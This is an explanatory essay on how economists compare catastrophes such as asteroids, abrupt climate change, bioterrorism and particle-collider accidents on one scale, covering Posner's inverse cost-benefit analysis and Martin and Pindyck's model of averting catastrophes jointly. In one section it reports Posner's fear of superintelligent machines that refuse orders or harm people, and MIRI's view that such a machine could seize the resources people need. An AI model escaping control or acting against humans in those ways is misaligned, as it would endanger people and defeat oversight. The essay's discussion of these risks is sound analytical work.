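# Ranking climate change, pandemics, AI and other catastrophes on one economic scale

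## What it takes to compare unlike catastrophes

In the economics of risk, a catastrophe is an event large enough to change a whole society's consumption or population. Consumption here means roughly everything that people use and enjoy in a year. Climate change, a pandemic, a nuclear war, an asteroid or an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control could each cause a catastrophe. These dangers have little in common as objects of study, and different experts and agencies deal with them. But the money to prevent them comes out of the same income, and a small branch of economics studies how to weigh them against one another.

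Research on global catastrophic risks is a young field. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), a paper by economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, cites a count of about 10 studies in 2010 and about 150 in 2023. Early work dealt mostly with natural hazards. Researchers turned to climate change around 2010 and to AI in the last decade. Most cost-benefit studies still assess one risk at a time.

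Governments sometimes have to assess unlike catastrophes together. A US law required the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate a single assessment of AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The research organisation RAND (2024) did the analysis. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* gives estimates of likelihood and consequences only "where feasible", so the material was uneven even at this first stage.

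*Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (American Economic Association, 2015) gives sample costs for policies against catastrophe: $40 million a year for research that could forestall a deadly pandemic, $500 million for a space telescope to spot asteroids, and $2 billion to harden power grids against an electromagnetic pulse. A rich country could easily afford all three, so there may be no need to rank them. The essay *How does climate stack up against other worst-case scenarios?* argues roughly that we would have to choose among such policies if they used up everything we have, but that we seem to be nowhere near that.

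That is fair for telescopes, but less convincing for the largest dangers, where serious prevention could take a noticeable share of national income. *Averting Catastrophes*, by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015), notes that the amounts a society would be willing to pay to remove each of several catastrophes might add up to 110% of its output, which is more than it can spend. At some point between the cost of a telescope and that total, society has to choose which catastrophes to prevent.

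### Four inputs

Any economic ranking of catastrophes needs estimates of how likely each one is, how large the loss would be, how much prevention would cost, and how much it would reduce the risk.

Analysts usually express the probability of a type of catastrophe as an arrival rate, λ, which is the average number of times it occurs per year. A λ of 0.01 means once a century on average. Analysts also have to decide whether the event can happen more than once. Martin and Pindyck suggest that a climate catastrophe might reasonably count as a single event, while a "mega-virus" or a nuclear war could recur.

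The loss from a catastrophe is commonly expressed as a share of consumption, and it matters a good deal whether that loss is temporary or permanent. A society that loses 20% for one year and then recovers suffers badly that year, but a permanent loss lowers consumption in every later year too. In Martin and Pindyck's model the drop is permanent, and growth resumes from the lower level.

Some prevention costs recur every year, like the pandemic research above, while others are paid once, like the telescope. To make them comparable, Martin and Pindyck express every cost as a permanent tax on consumption, at a rate τ just high enough to pay for the prevention. If τ is 0.02, people give up 2% of their consumption every year from now on.

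The last input, and the easiest to forget, is an estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk. A telescope can detect asteroids but not deflect them, so it lowers the risk only if somebody can act on the warning. Much of the theory starts by assuming that spending eliminates a danger entirely, because this simplifies the algebra. The Taiwanese paper instead uses a 50% cut in risk as its main case, following an earlier argument that halving a risk of extinction is a more sensible aim than eliminating it.

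### A large danger can be a poor buy

The first two inputs determine the size of a danger, and all four are needed to determine the value of acting on it. Ranking dangers by size can therefore give a completely different order than ranking them by the value of acting on them.

Suppose one risk costs a society 0.5% of its consumption in an average year, and no known technology can reduce it. Another costs 0.05%, and a programme costing 0.01% would halve it, saving 0.025%. The first risk is ten times as large, but spending money on it would achieve nothing. A ranking by size would therefore put the first risk on top even though only the second is worth spending money on.

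A gamma-ray burst, a flash of radiation from a distant star, could in principle end human life, and *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites an estimate of one extinction-level burst per billion years. The paper's model treats such natural risks as background risks, which shorten humanity's expected future but which no policy can reduce. It also includes asteroids in this group, which is odd given the American Economic Association's telescope. Whether policy can reduce a risk depends on the technology available at the time, and reasonable analysts can disagree about which risks belong in the background.

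Martin and Pindyck call removing a risk "economically infeasible" when it would cost more than the most society would pay. This can be true even when engineers know exactly how to remove the risk.

The size of a danger can still be a useful guide. The Taiwanese paper gives a hypothetical example in which the largest extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and the second largest is 1 in 10 billion. Cutting the first by a tenth would do about 20,000 times as much good as halving the second. With a gap that large, tractability (how far effort can shift the risk) would have to differ enormously to change the order. For man-made risks, however, nobody knows the gaps so well.

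### The measures

The simplest way to measure a danger is by its expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $1,000 and a 1-in-10 chance of losing $100 both have an expected loss of $10. Many economists object to treating two risks as equal because their expected losses match when the possible losses are very large.

The objection rests on risk aversion, written η (eta), which measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. If a person's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes worth twice as much to them when η is 1 and four times as much when η is 2. The usual formula for welfare at η = 2 is −1/c, where c is consumption. The negative sign doesn't matter because only differences in welfare count.

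Willingness to pay, written w, is the largest share of consumption, now and for ever, that society would give up to remove a risk. Martin and Pindyck give an example with two dates, today and later. Consumption is 1 today, and a catastrophe is certain to cut it to a half at the later date. With η = 2 and no discounting, welfare is −1 today and −2 later, or −3 in all. If people gave up a third of their consumption at both dates to avoid the catastrophe, they would consume two-thirds each time, and welfare would be −1.5 twice, again −3. They are as well off either way, so w is one-third. A prevention tax below that is worth paying when this is the only catastrophe in view. Because w describes only the demand side, it sets a ceiling on the price society would pay but does not measure what prevention costs.

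Most of the benefits of prevention lie in the future, so valuing them involves discounting, which gives later benefits less weight than present ones. *Discounting* (HM Treasury, 2026) gives Britain's official rate as 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and 3% for the next 45. At those rates, a benefit of £100 in 50 years counts for just under £20 today. Only half a percentage point of the 3.5% is the time preference rate (δ), which discounts future welfare simply because it is in the future. Another two points reflect the expectation that people will be richer and so value an extra pound less.

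The remaining percentage point of the discount rate is an allowance for "catastrophic risk", meaning unpredictable disruptions that an ordinary appraisal leaves out. A normal British appraisal therefore gives the future less weight because a disaster might happen. That may be sensible for a railway, which a disaster could make worthless, but it is an odd starting point for a project whose purpose is to prevent or soften the disaster.

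In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend discount rates of 3% for standard projects and 1.5% for what they call social insurance, such as preparing for pandemics, because such projects pay off most when society is at its poorest. Both rates fall by half a point after year 30. A benefit of £100 in 50 years therefore counts as about £25 today for a standard project and about £52 for social insurance. For the very largest projects, they warn against relying too heavily on a fixed table of rates and recommend an explicit analysis of welfare.

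Deaths must also be given a money value to be compared with lost consumption. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of preventing one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, gives the example of 100,000 people who are each willing to pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. That figure values small reductions in risk rather than any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated 2026), uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

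That figure allows a rough test of whether the pandemic research is worth its cost. Spending forty million dollars a year is worthwhile if it prevents about three expected deaths a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year brings a 1% chance of a pandemic that would kill a million Americans. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, so the research would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance from 1% to 0.9997%. This is a very small reduction, but the calculation doesn't show whether the research would achieve it. The calculation also uses a price based on people's choices about small risks, and it is harder to convert mass death into a loss of consumption.

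### Two risks, two rankings

The measures can rank risks differently. For example, hypothetical risk A has a 1% chance each year of destroying 20% of that year's consumption, a loss comparable to a bad depression. Risk B has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying 80%, which would be closer to the collapse of ordinary life.

By expected loss, A is clearly worse: 1% of 20% is 0.2% of consumption a year, against 0.08% for B.

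Measuring the same two risks by welfare, with η = 2, reverses their ranking. If normal consumption is 1, normal welfare is −1. If A strikes, consumption falls to 0.8 and welfare to −1.25, a drop of 0.25. Multiplying that by the 1% chance of A gives an expected loss of 0.0025. If B strikes, consumption falls to 0.2 and welfare to −5, a drop of 4. Multiplying that by the 0.1% chance of B gives an expected loss of 0.0040, so B is worse on this scale.

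The table repeats the calculation for several values of η to show how much risk aversion it takes to reverse the ranking. Welfare is scaled so that a very small loss counts at its face value.

| η | Where the value comes from | Risk A | Risk B | Worse risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain expected loss | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | A |
| 1 | HM Treasury | 0.0022 | 0.0016 | A |
| 1.25 | Freeman and Groom | 0.0023 | 0.0020 | A |
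| 2 | Low end of the range in Martin and Pindyck | 0.0025 | 0.0040 | B |
| 5 | High end of that range | 0.0036 | 0.1560 | B |

The ranking reverses at an η of about 1.44, which is within the range of 1 to 1.5 that Freeman and Groom consider plausible for Britain. Martin and Pindyck report that work in finance and macroeconomics puts η between 2 and 5 or even higher. A ministry that applied its everyday value of η to catastrophes would rank A first, while a financial economist would rank B first and, at the top of the finance range, judge it about forty times as bad as A. The American Economic Association describes the same tendency in Martin and Pindyck's numerical example, where society becomes keener to avert unlikely but very costly disasters as risk aversion rises.

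High risk aversion also makes the result sensitive to the estimated size of the loss. If B destroys 90% of consumption instead of 80%, its expected loss rises only from 0.08% to 0.09%, but its welfare loss at η = 2 more than doubles, from 0.0040 to 0.0090. As the loss approaches 100% of consumption, the welfare loss grows without limit, so this formula cannot put a finite value on a total loss.

Even with η settled at 2, the choice of which dangers to act on depends on the cost of removing them as well as their ranking. At that value, society would give up about 0.25% of a year's consumption to be free of A for the year, and about 0.40% to be free of B. If removing A costs 0.1% and removing B costs 0.5%, then A is worth removing and B is not, although B is the greater danger.

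Economists and their critics disagree about how to use these inputs. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applies a separate cost-benefit test to each catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck argue that society has to consider catastrophes together when choosing which to avert, because paying to avert one changes how much it is worth paying to avert another. Other writers count the lives at stake, and some include the future generations that extinction would prevent. The remaining critics reject a single scale, some arguing that the probabilities are too uncertain to support one and others that a single total hides who gains and who loses.

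## Posner: one cost-benefit test for each catastrophe

Richard Posner (1939–2026) was a federal judge in Chicago who applied economics to the law for much of his career. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) he applied it to disasters that could kill a large part of humanity. He used the word catastrophe for an event of very low probability whose harm would be so great and sudden that it would seem to break with everything before it. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005) describes a 2005 lecture in which he spoke of events that threaten all or very large parts of the world's population.

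In *The Big One* (2007), a long review of the book, Edward Parson explains that Posner sorts the dangers into natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, side effects of productive activity, and deliberate attacks. Posner then studies one from each group: asteroids, an accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He drops earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and the loss of species because he thinks them too small. That cut-off was not very firm, since Posner lists natural epidemics in *Coping with catastrophic risks*, a Project Syndicate column from a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. There he cites the influenza of 1918–19, which killed between 20 and 40 million people.

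### Why Posner left out superintelligent machines

Posner put AI among the scientific accidents. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, collects the main passages. He wrote that robots more intelligent than humans might arrive "decades, not centuries, hence", and that people "may turn out to be the twenty-first century's chimpanzees". He thought that a robot could be destructive without being conscious, and that a computer that reached human intelligence would probably soon surpass it. The Mises Institute's hostile review, *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours*, quotes his fear that such robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us".

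MIRI finds most of this close to its own view, although Posner seems to have known of only one earlier writer on the subject, the inventor Ray Kurzweil. But Posner worried about machines that become self-aware and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species". MIRI worries that a powerful machine with almost any goal would have a use for the resources that keep people alive, so it could be dangerous without rebelling.

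Posner nevertheless gave AI no cost-benefit analysis. His reason, according to Parson, was that the danger would become real only after decades of scientific advance. That delay doesn't make the danger small, and the reason is hard to reconcile with his decision to keep abrupt climate change, which might also be decades away. In *Catastrophe*, a review on his investment blog, Peter (2005) was disappointed that AI got so little attention.

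### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

An ordinary cost-benefit test compares the expected loss from an event with the cost of prevention. For some of Posner's dangers nobody knows the probability, so he did the calculation backwards. He took what the government already spends on a risk each year and divided it by the loss that the event would cause:

implied yearly probability = yearly spending ÷ loss

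If a country spends $1 million a year on a danger that would cost it $1 billion, the implied probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, because at that probability the expected loss is also $1 million a year. If the best available guess at the real probability is much higher, the country is probably spending too little.

A cost-benefit test must measure spending and risk over the same period. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century on average, or 2,500 a year. Warning systems would probably cost less than those yearly losses. Moving everybody away from the coast would save more lives, but it would usually cost more than the losses.

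An earlier version of the idea appeared in a 1947 American court case about a barge. Judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it guards against. Posner had written about this "Hand rule" since 1972.

Government officials need not believe the implied probability. In his Project Syndicate column, Posner gives several reasons why they might spend too little even when they understand the danger. A politician with a few years in office will probably be gone before a once-in-a-century disaster arrives, officials can attend to only so many risks, and each country hopes that a richer one will pay. In his lecture he added "imagination cost", by which he meant that these hazards are too weird for most people to take seriously.

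### Asteroids

Posner puts US spending on asteroids at $4 million a year, which NASA used to map the large ones. His worst case is an asteroid 10 kilometres across that kills everyone. He counts 6 billion deaths, doubles the number to allow for people who would never be born, and values each life at $50,000, for a total loss of $600 trillion. Spending $4 million a year would match the expected loss if the chance of a strike were about 1 in 150 million a year. Such an asteroid strikes once every 50 to 100 million years, so the spending looks roughly right.

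The result is very different for an asteroid 2 kilometres across that kills 1.5 billion people. Posner now values each life at $2 million, so the loss is $3 quadrillion (3,000 trillion). The spending implies a probability of about 1 in 750 million a year, but the actual probability is about 1 in 250,000, so by this test the spending is too low by a factor of 3,000.

Of these two losses, the one from killing a quarter of humanity is, oddly, five times the one from killing everybody, because of a rule that Parson calls Posner's "strangest proposal". Posner accepts the usual value of a statistical life, a few million dollars in a rich country, but divides it by 100 for any risk of death below one in a million.

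Posner gives three arguments for the cut, and Parson rejects them all. Posner says that studies of what people pay for safety don't cover such tiny risks. Parson replies that they could hardly do so, since the sums would be a few dollars or less, and that a lack of evidence doesn't support a lower value. Posner also says that people ignore very small risks, but they tend to exaggerate the ones that seem unknown, uncontrollable or dreadful. Finally, Posner says that the amount people will pay stops being proportional to the risk when risks get large, and suggests that something similar might happen when they get small. Parson replies that the standard theory predicts a constant value of life for all risks below about 1 in 1,000.

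Under this rule, if a government cut a risk from just above one in a million to just below it, the measured loss would fall by 99%, even though the danger had hardly changed.

In Posner's defence, he used the low value only for the two least likely events, to get a lower bound on the loss. If more spending is justified at $50,000 a life, it is also justified at $2 million. But his more reassuring result depends on the lower value. At $2 million a life, extinction would cost $24 quadrillion, and the implied probability would fall to 1 in 6 billion. Spending on the largest asteroids would then be too low by a factor of at least 60.

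Ronald Bailey's report on Posner's lecture, *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* in Reason, offers a partial check on these numbers. Bailey gives the same $3 quadrillion and an implied probability of 1 in 769 million. But he puts the real probability of the smaller strike at 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million, which is the rate for the 10-kilometre asteroid, so somebody seems to have confused the two strikes.

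A more serious problem is that Posner compares an American budget with a worldwide loss. Americans were about 5% of humanity, so their share of the deaths would be about 75 million. He values an American life at $7 million, which makes the American loss $525 trillion. Even counting only that loss, the spending would be too low by a factor of about 500, so his conclusion about the smaller asteroid still holds.

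### Abrupt climate change

Gradual warming did not worry Posner much. He cited an estimate that it would cost $4 trillion through 2105, in present value, and thought this too small to justify the cost of stopping the warming. Parson points out that Posner misread the estimate. Roughly half of it was what people would pay to avoid a 1% risk of a climate catastrophe, which Posner wanted to consider separately.

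Posner's example is a sudden change that permanently lowers output by 20%. In the lecture he described it as abrupt warming of 14 degrees Fahrenheit, or about 8 degrees Celsius. His figures imply a US economy of about $10 trillion, so the loss is $2 trillion a year forever. At his discount rate of 3%, the present value of that loss is $2 trillion ÷ 0.03, or about $67 trillion.

Posner put US spending on climate change at $1.7 billion a year and the implied probability at 1 in 388,000. But $1.7 billion divided by $67 trillion is about 1 in 39,000. Parson found this tenfold error in the book, and Bailey's report in Reason shows that Posner repeated the wrong figure in his lecture.

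Parson makes two further corrections. Posner counted only spending on climate science, about $2 billion in Parson's rounding, and left out about $3 billion for technology. Posner also assumed that the loss would begin at once, but it would probably begin some decades later, which lowers its present value. With both changes, Parson gets an implied probability of about 1 in 10,000 a year. A delay of 30 years would give a figure closer to 1 in 5,500, but the difference hardly matters in a calculation this rough.

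Parson took expert surveys and evidence about ice sheets to suggest a real probability of between 1 in 1,000 and several percent over the century, or between 1 in 100,000 and a few in 10,000 a year. The corrected figure falls within that range, so Posner's test gives no clear sign that the US was spending too little. Parson thinks that spending might have been about right, or that one might want to spend up to ten times more on the most cautious assumptions.

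Posner could still be right about climate policy. He wanted a substantial tax on emissions to give companies a reason to develop cleaner technology, and Parson thinks that is roughly right. But Posner based the proposal on a separate argument about how markets respond to a tax, and he gave neither the size of the tax nor an estimate of what the emissions cuts would cost.

### Bioterrorism

Posner imagines an attack with an engineered disease that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the deaths cost $700 trillion, and he adds $300 trillion for suffering and other harm, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending about $2 billion a year to prevent such an attack, so the implied annual probability, at which spending equals the expected loss, is 1 in 500,000.

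Posner said that the real probability was much higher, but he didn't say how much. The method doesn't require a precise estimate, but it does require a rough one, and for bioterrorism he had only his judgement. Parson shares that judgement and guesses a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, but admits that no well-founded estimate exists.

In Reason, Bailey questioned the spending side of the ratio, asking why Posner counted only direct spending on biodefence. Intelligence work, military action against terrorists and medical research also help, and with these included Bailey guessed an implied probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For a loss of $1 quadrillion, that would mean useful spending of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, which looks high. Still, most of his range lies inside Parson's, so whether a gap exists can depend on what counts as spending.

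Posner could be wary of statistics about terrorism. In a 2005 online chat, a participant supposed that he was more likely to be killed by a car than by a terrorist, and Posner asked how he could know that. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) took this as proof that Posner had abandoned cost-benefit methods. This seems a little harsh, since past deaths are a poor guide to the risk of an attack that has never happened. But the same doubt applies to any probability he might compare with his 1 in 500,000.

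### The collider

In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started a machine that smashes heavy atomic nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, which physicists think very unlikely, one might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it turned the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across.

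Two teams of physicists, one for Brookhaven and one for CERN, the European laboratory, looked for limits on the risk. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, yet the Moon and the stars still exist. From this the CERN team calculated that the probability of disaster was no more than 1 in 500 million a year. The Brookhaven team gave several limits, and the middle one was 1 in 500,000. Parson treats that figure as yearly, but the physicist Adrian Kent gives it for the machine's whole ten-year run. Posner chose 1 in 10 million a year, which lies between the two teams' results and which he based on an early draft.

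Inverse cost-benefit analysis doesn't help much here. Posner says nobody was spending anything to reduce the risk, which makes the implied probability zero. Parson suggests the safety studies might count as spending of $1 million a year, which would make the implied probability 1 in 600 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test of the machine is more useful.

Posner supposes that the collider's research is worth $250 million a year. Over ten years, at a discount rate of 3%, its present value is about $2.1 billion. The collider costs $1.7 billion, which leaves a gain of about $400 million. But a 1 in 10 million chance each year of losing $600 trillion is an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years. Including it turns the gain into a loss of about $100 million, so the collider fails the cost-benefit test.

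This result is easy to reverse. With the CERN limit, the risk costs only about $10 million and the collider passes. If lives are worth $2 million instead of $50,000, the same risk costs about $400 million and the collider fails again. If the research is worth a little less than $200 million a year, the collider isn't worth building even with no risk. Posner suspected that the research's true value might be close to zero. Parson concludes that the calculation is a good discipline because it makes people ask what the research is for, but that it can't settle the decision.

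In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) had already argued that the physicists were treating extinction too lightly. The Brookhaven team at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent's criticism. The CERN team's limit was 1 in 50 million over ten years. Multiplied by 6 billion people, that allows an expected 120 deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN team called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

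The 120 deaths and the $10 million describe the same risk, because doubling the deaths to account for future lives, valuing each life at $50,000 and discounting over ten years gives about $10 million. Kent's objection therefore also applies to Posner's low value of life, although Kent doesn't mention Posner.

Kent also compared the collider with British policy on nuclear waste, which he summarises as allowing at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Scaled to 6 billion deaths, that gives a limit of about 1 in a million billion a year. The CERN limit is about two million times higher, and Kent's standard becomes far stricter if future generations count.

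Some object that Kent looks at costs and ignores benefits. He accepts that this is partly fair, since basic research has a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. But he says this could only show that the risk was worth taking, whereas the laboratories had claimed it was negligible. Others proposed an "asteroid test", which accepts a man-made risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent answers that one danger does not excuse adding another, just as a company that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that everybody dies anyway.

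None of this means the collider was dangerous. The teams calculated the highest risk consistent with what astronomers observe, and Kent says the real risk is zero if current physics is right. He was concerned with how safe an experiment should have to be, and wanted society to decide that beforehand, with help from experts who had no stake in the experiment. He thought other dangers were undervalued in the same way, and that the small chance of catastrophic climate change might turn out to cost more than ordinary warming.

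### Total spending and the next dollar

The table lists the cases, with Parson's corrections to the climate figures. The last column shows how many times larger the estimated probability is than the implied one.

| Danger | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Estimated yearly probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, 10 km | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50–100 million | 1.5 to 3 |
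| Asteroid, 2 km | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 | 3,000 |
| Abrupt climate change | $5 billion | $67 trillion, less if delayed | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 to a few in 10,000 | 0.1 to a few |
| Bioterrorism | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 (Parson's guess) | 50 to 5,000 |
| Collider | $0 to $1 million | $600 trillion | 0 to 1 in 600 million | upper limits only | unknown |

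Parson's main technical objection is that Posner calculates the implied probability from total spending, whereas a sensible budget depends on what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose that 1% more spending lowers the probability of a disaster by *a*%. With spending E, probability P and loss L, the extra spending costs 0.01 × E and reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × *a* × P × L. At the best level of spending these two amounts are equal, so E/L = *a* × P. Posner's test compares E/L with P alone, which is right only if *a* is 1.

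If *a* is 0.1, the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss, and a tenfold gap in the last column is no cause for concern. If nothing can reduce the danger, *a* is 0 and so is the best budget. A danger might also be so easy to remove that a small budget is enough.

The rule can be badly wrong about how much to spend, as the bioterrorism figures show. At the top of Parson's range, a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 quadrillion is an expected loss of $10 trillion a year. That is about the size of the US economy in Posner's climate example, and nobody would suggest spending that much on biodefence.

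But Posner used the rule to compare orders of magnitude and learn whether spending should rise or fall, not to set budgets, and Parson agrees that this earns him some leeway. The defence is a good one when the gap between expected loss and spending is very wide. The expected loss from the 2-kilometre asteroid is $12 billion a year, so spending another $4 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one part in 3,000. Better telescopes, with some plan for deflecting what they find, could very likely do that.

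The defence is much weaker for climate change. At a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is at most $6.7 billion a year, so another $5 billion would have to cut the risk by three-quarters to be worth spending. Whether it could depends on energy technology, which the ratio doesn't measure.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Posner's catastrophes range from a 20% fall in output to the destruction of the planet, and Parson complains that Posner never settles on a threshold. Parson thinks a 20% loss should not have qualified under the definition at the start of the book, and he would set the threshold at the destruction of advanced civilisation. *Public policy towards catastrophe*, a later chapter (Posner 2008), loosened the term further by opening with the flooding of New Orleans in 2005. Engineers had put the chance of that flood at 0.33% a year, or almost 10% over thirty years.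 It killed about one person for every 250 who died in the Indian Ocean tsunami, and Posner used it to argue that a disaster can cause an enormous loss without a large death toll.

A loose definition does limited harm, because each calculation uses a specific loss, and expected losses of any size can go on the same scale. Analyzing one size of event and ignoring the rest does more harm, as the two asteroids show. Parson suspects that for climate change and bioterrorism, medium-sized disasters may add up to more expected loss than the very worst ones.

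He also has second thoughts about leaving climate change out. The asteroid and collider cases involve extremely small probabilities, and he doubts that any climate scientist could rule out civilisation-ending climate change at probabilities that small, even though official assessments hardly discuss it.

### Responses other than spending

Dividing a budget by a loss makes most sense when spending is the main way to reduce the danger. That is true of asteroids, where the government can buy telescopes and perhaps a way to deflect them. Climate policy depends more on taxes and rules that change what private companies do. The only evident way to avoid a collider accident is to restrict a branch of physics, which Parson sees as a choice about how much a society values knowledge. The main defences against bioterrorism are police powers, controls on research and limits on civil liberties, and a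 $2 billion budget doesn't reflect their drawbacks.

Posner proposed a centre to assess catastrophic risks, an international environmental agency, a board with power to forbid unduly dangerous research and, more contentiously, limits on foreigners' advanced study of science in the US. A reviewer quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) thought few of these ideas had a realistic chance in America. But Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, notes that Posner meant them as hypothetical proposals for discussion.

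Posner called cost-benefit analysis an indispensable step in a rational decision, but he did not propose that it should determine the decision. That is a fair answer to critics who accuse him of reducing everything to money. But it is a large concession, because on bioterrorism he abandoned the calculation and argued directly that civil libertarians exaggerate the harm of new restrictions.

Parson has some sympathy with this, since an attack on that scale would surely bring much harsher restrictions than anyone was proposing. But he thinks Posner is one-sided, because the advocates of security had done just as little to show that they cared about liberty. Any serious debate about which measures work would also have to be partly secret, and Parson does not know whom to trust with it.

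## Martin and Pindyck: choosing among catastrophes together

Posner tested each catastrophe separately. In "Averting Catastrophes", Martin and Pindyck argue that separate tests can give the wrong answer when the dangers, or the sums needed to prevent them, are large enough to change how rich a whole society is. Their subtitle, "The Strange Economics of Scylla and Charybdis", refers to the sea monster and the whirlpool in the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus could avoid either one but not both.

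Their simplest example extends the two-date example, in which society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert a single catastrophe that halves later consumption. It adds a second catastrophe, also certain, that halves later consumption again, to a quarter of its original level. With η still at 2, welfare is −1 today and −4 later, or −5 in all.

If society averts one of the two catastrophes, later consumption is one half and welfare is −3 before society pays for prevention. People could give up 40% of their consumption at both dates before welfare fell back to −5. The other catastrophe makes people poorer, so each unit of consumption saved matters more, and willingness to pay to avert the first rises from 33% to 40%. This is the effect of background risk, meaning the other catastrophes that remain possible.

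People would give up 60% of their income to avert both catastrophes, which would raise welfare to −2 before they pay. This is less than the 40% plus 40% they would give up to avert each one separately, because each further sacrifice of income hurts more.

Suppose that averting each of two catastrophes costs 35% of consumption. Each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because averting one while the other remains a threat is worth 40%. But welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert only one. Once one catastrophe is averted, no other threat remains alongside the second, and averting that one is worth only 33%, which is less than it costs.

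### The model

The full model has no end date, and catastrophes arrive at random. Without them, consumption per person would grow at a steady rate g. Each type of catastrophe has its own arrival rate λ, and each time it strikes, it permanently removes a random share of consumption. The types are independent, and each can strike repeatedly. Society has constant risk aversion η, which is above 1, and discounts future welfare at the time preference rate δ.

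Under these assumptions, society faces the same choice at every date. A society that has just lost a fifth of its consumption faces the same dangers as before, in percentage terms, and has the same attitude to them. A single permanent tax rate can therefore measure what prevention is worth, however many catastrophes have already struck.

Welfare then has a simple formula:

welfare = −1 ÷ [(η − 1) × R]

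where R = δ + (η − 1)g − (x₁ + x₂ + …)

Each x, the burden of one type of catastrophe, equals λ multiplied by the average of z^(1−η) − 1, where z is the share of consumption left after the event. For a catastrophe that always halves consumption, x equals λ when η is 2 and 7λ when η is 4. Welfare is negative, so a smaller R means a worse future. If the burdens together bring R down to zero, welfare becomes infinitely bad and the model yields no answer.

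### Benefits add and costs multiply

To compare prevention projects, Martin and Pindyck convert willingness to pay, w, and prevention cost, τ, into proportional changes in welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

B is the utility benefit of averting a catastrophe and K is the utility cost. At η = 2, for example, a 20% tax gives K = 1 ÷ 0.8 − 1 = 0.25.

Averting catastrophe 1 removes its burden, so R rises to R + x₁. By definition, w₁ is the share of consumption whose loss would exactly cancel this gain, so (1 − w₁)^(1−η) = (R + x₁) ÷ R and B₁ = x₁ ÷ R. Averting catastrophe 2 as well raises R to R + x₁ + x₂, so the joint benefit is the sum of the separate benefits, B₁ + B₂.

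Costs multiply because each tax applies to what the other taxes leave. After taxes of τ₁ and τ₂, people keep (1 − τ₁)(1 − τ₂) of their consumption, and in utility terms this becomes (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂). The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that makes V as large as possible:

V = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

If society does nothing, V is 1.

Each catastrophe averted adds to the top of this fraction but multiplies the bottom, so at some point averting another does more harm than good. This happens even when every project is small. Suppose there are many identical catastrophes, each with a willingness to pay of 2% and a cost of 1.5%. Averting any one of them would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but Martin and Pindyck point out in an earlier version of the paper that averting them all would reduce consumption almost to zero. The best number to avert is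 17 when η is 2, at a total cost of about 23% of consumption. It falls to 9 when η is 3 and to 6 when η is 4.

### The rising hurdle

Suppose society will definitely avert catastrophe 1 and is wondering about catastrophe 2. Adding catastrophe 2 raises V only if (1 + B₁ + B₂) ÷ (1 + B₁) is greater than 1 + K₂, which simplifies to:

B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

In an ordinary test, a project's ratio of benefit to cost has to exceed 1. In Martin and Pindyck's model, it has to exceed a hurdle rate equal to 1 plus the sum of the benefits (B) of society's other projects to avert catastrophes.

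The hurdle can be high. In one of the paper's examples, η is 3, and society would pay 60% of its consumption to avert catastrophe 1 and 20% to avert catastrophe 2. Averting catastrophe 2 costs only 10%, so its ratio of B to K is 2.4, but B₁ is 5.25, which puts the hurdle at 6.25, and catastrophe 2 falls short. Once catastrophe 1 is averted, averting catastrophe 2 is worth only about 4% of the remaining consumption.

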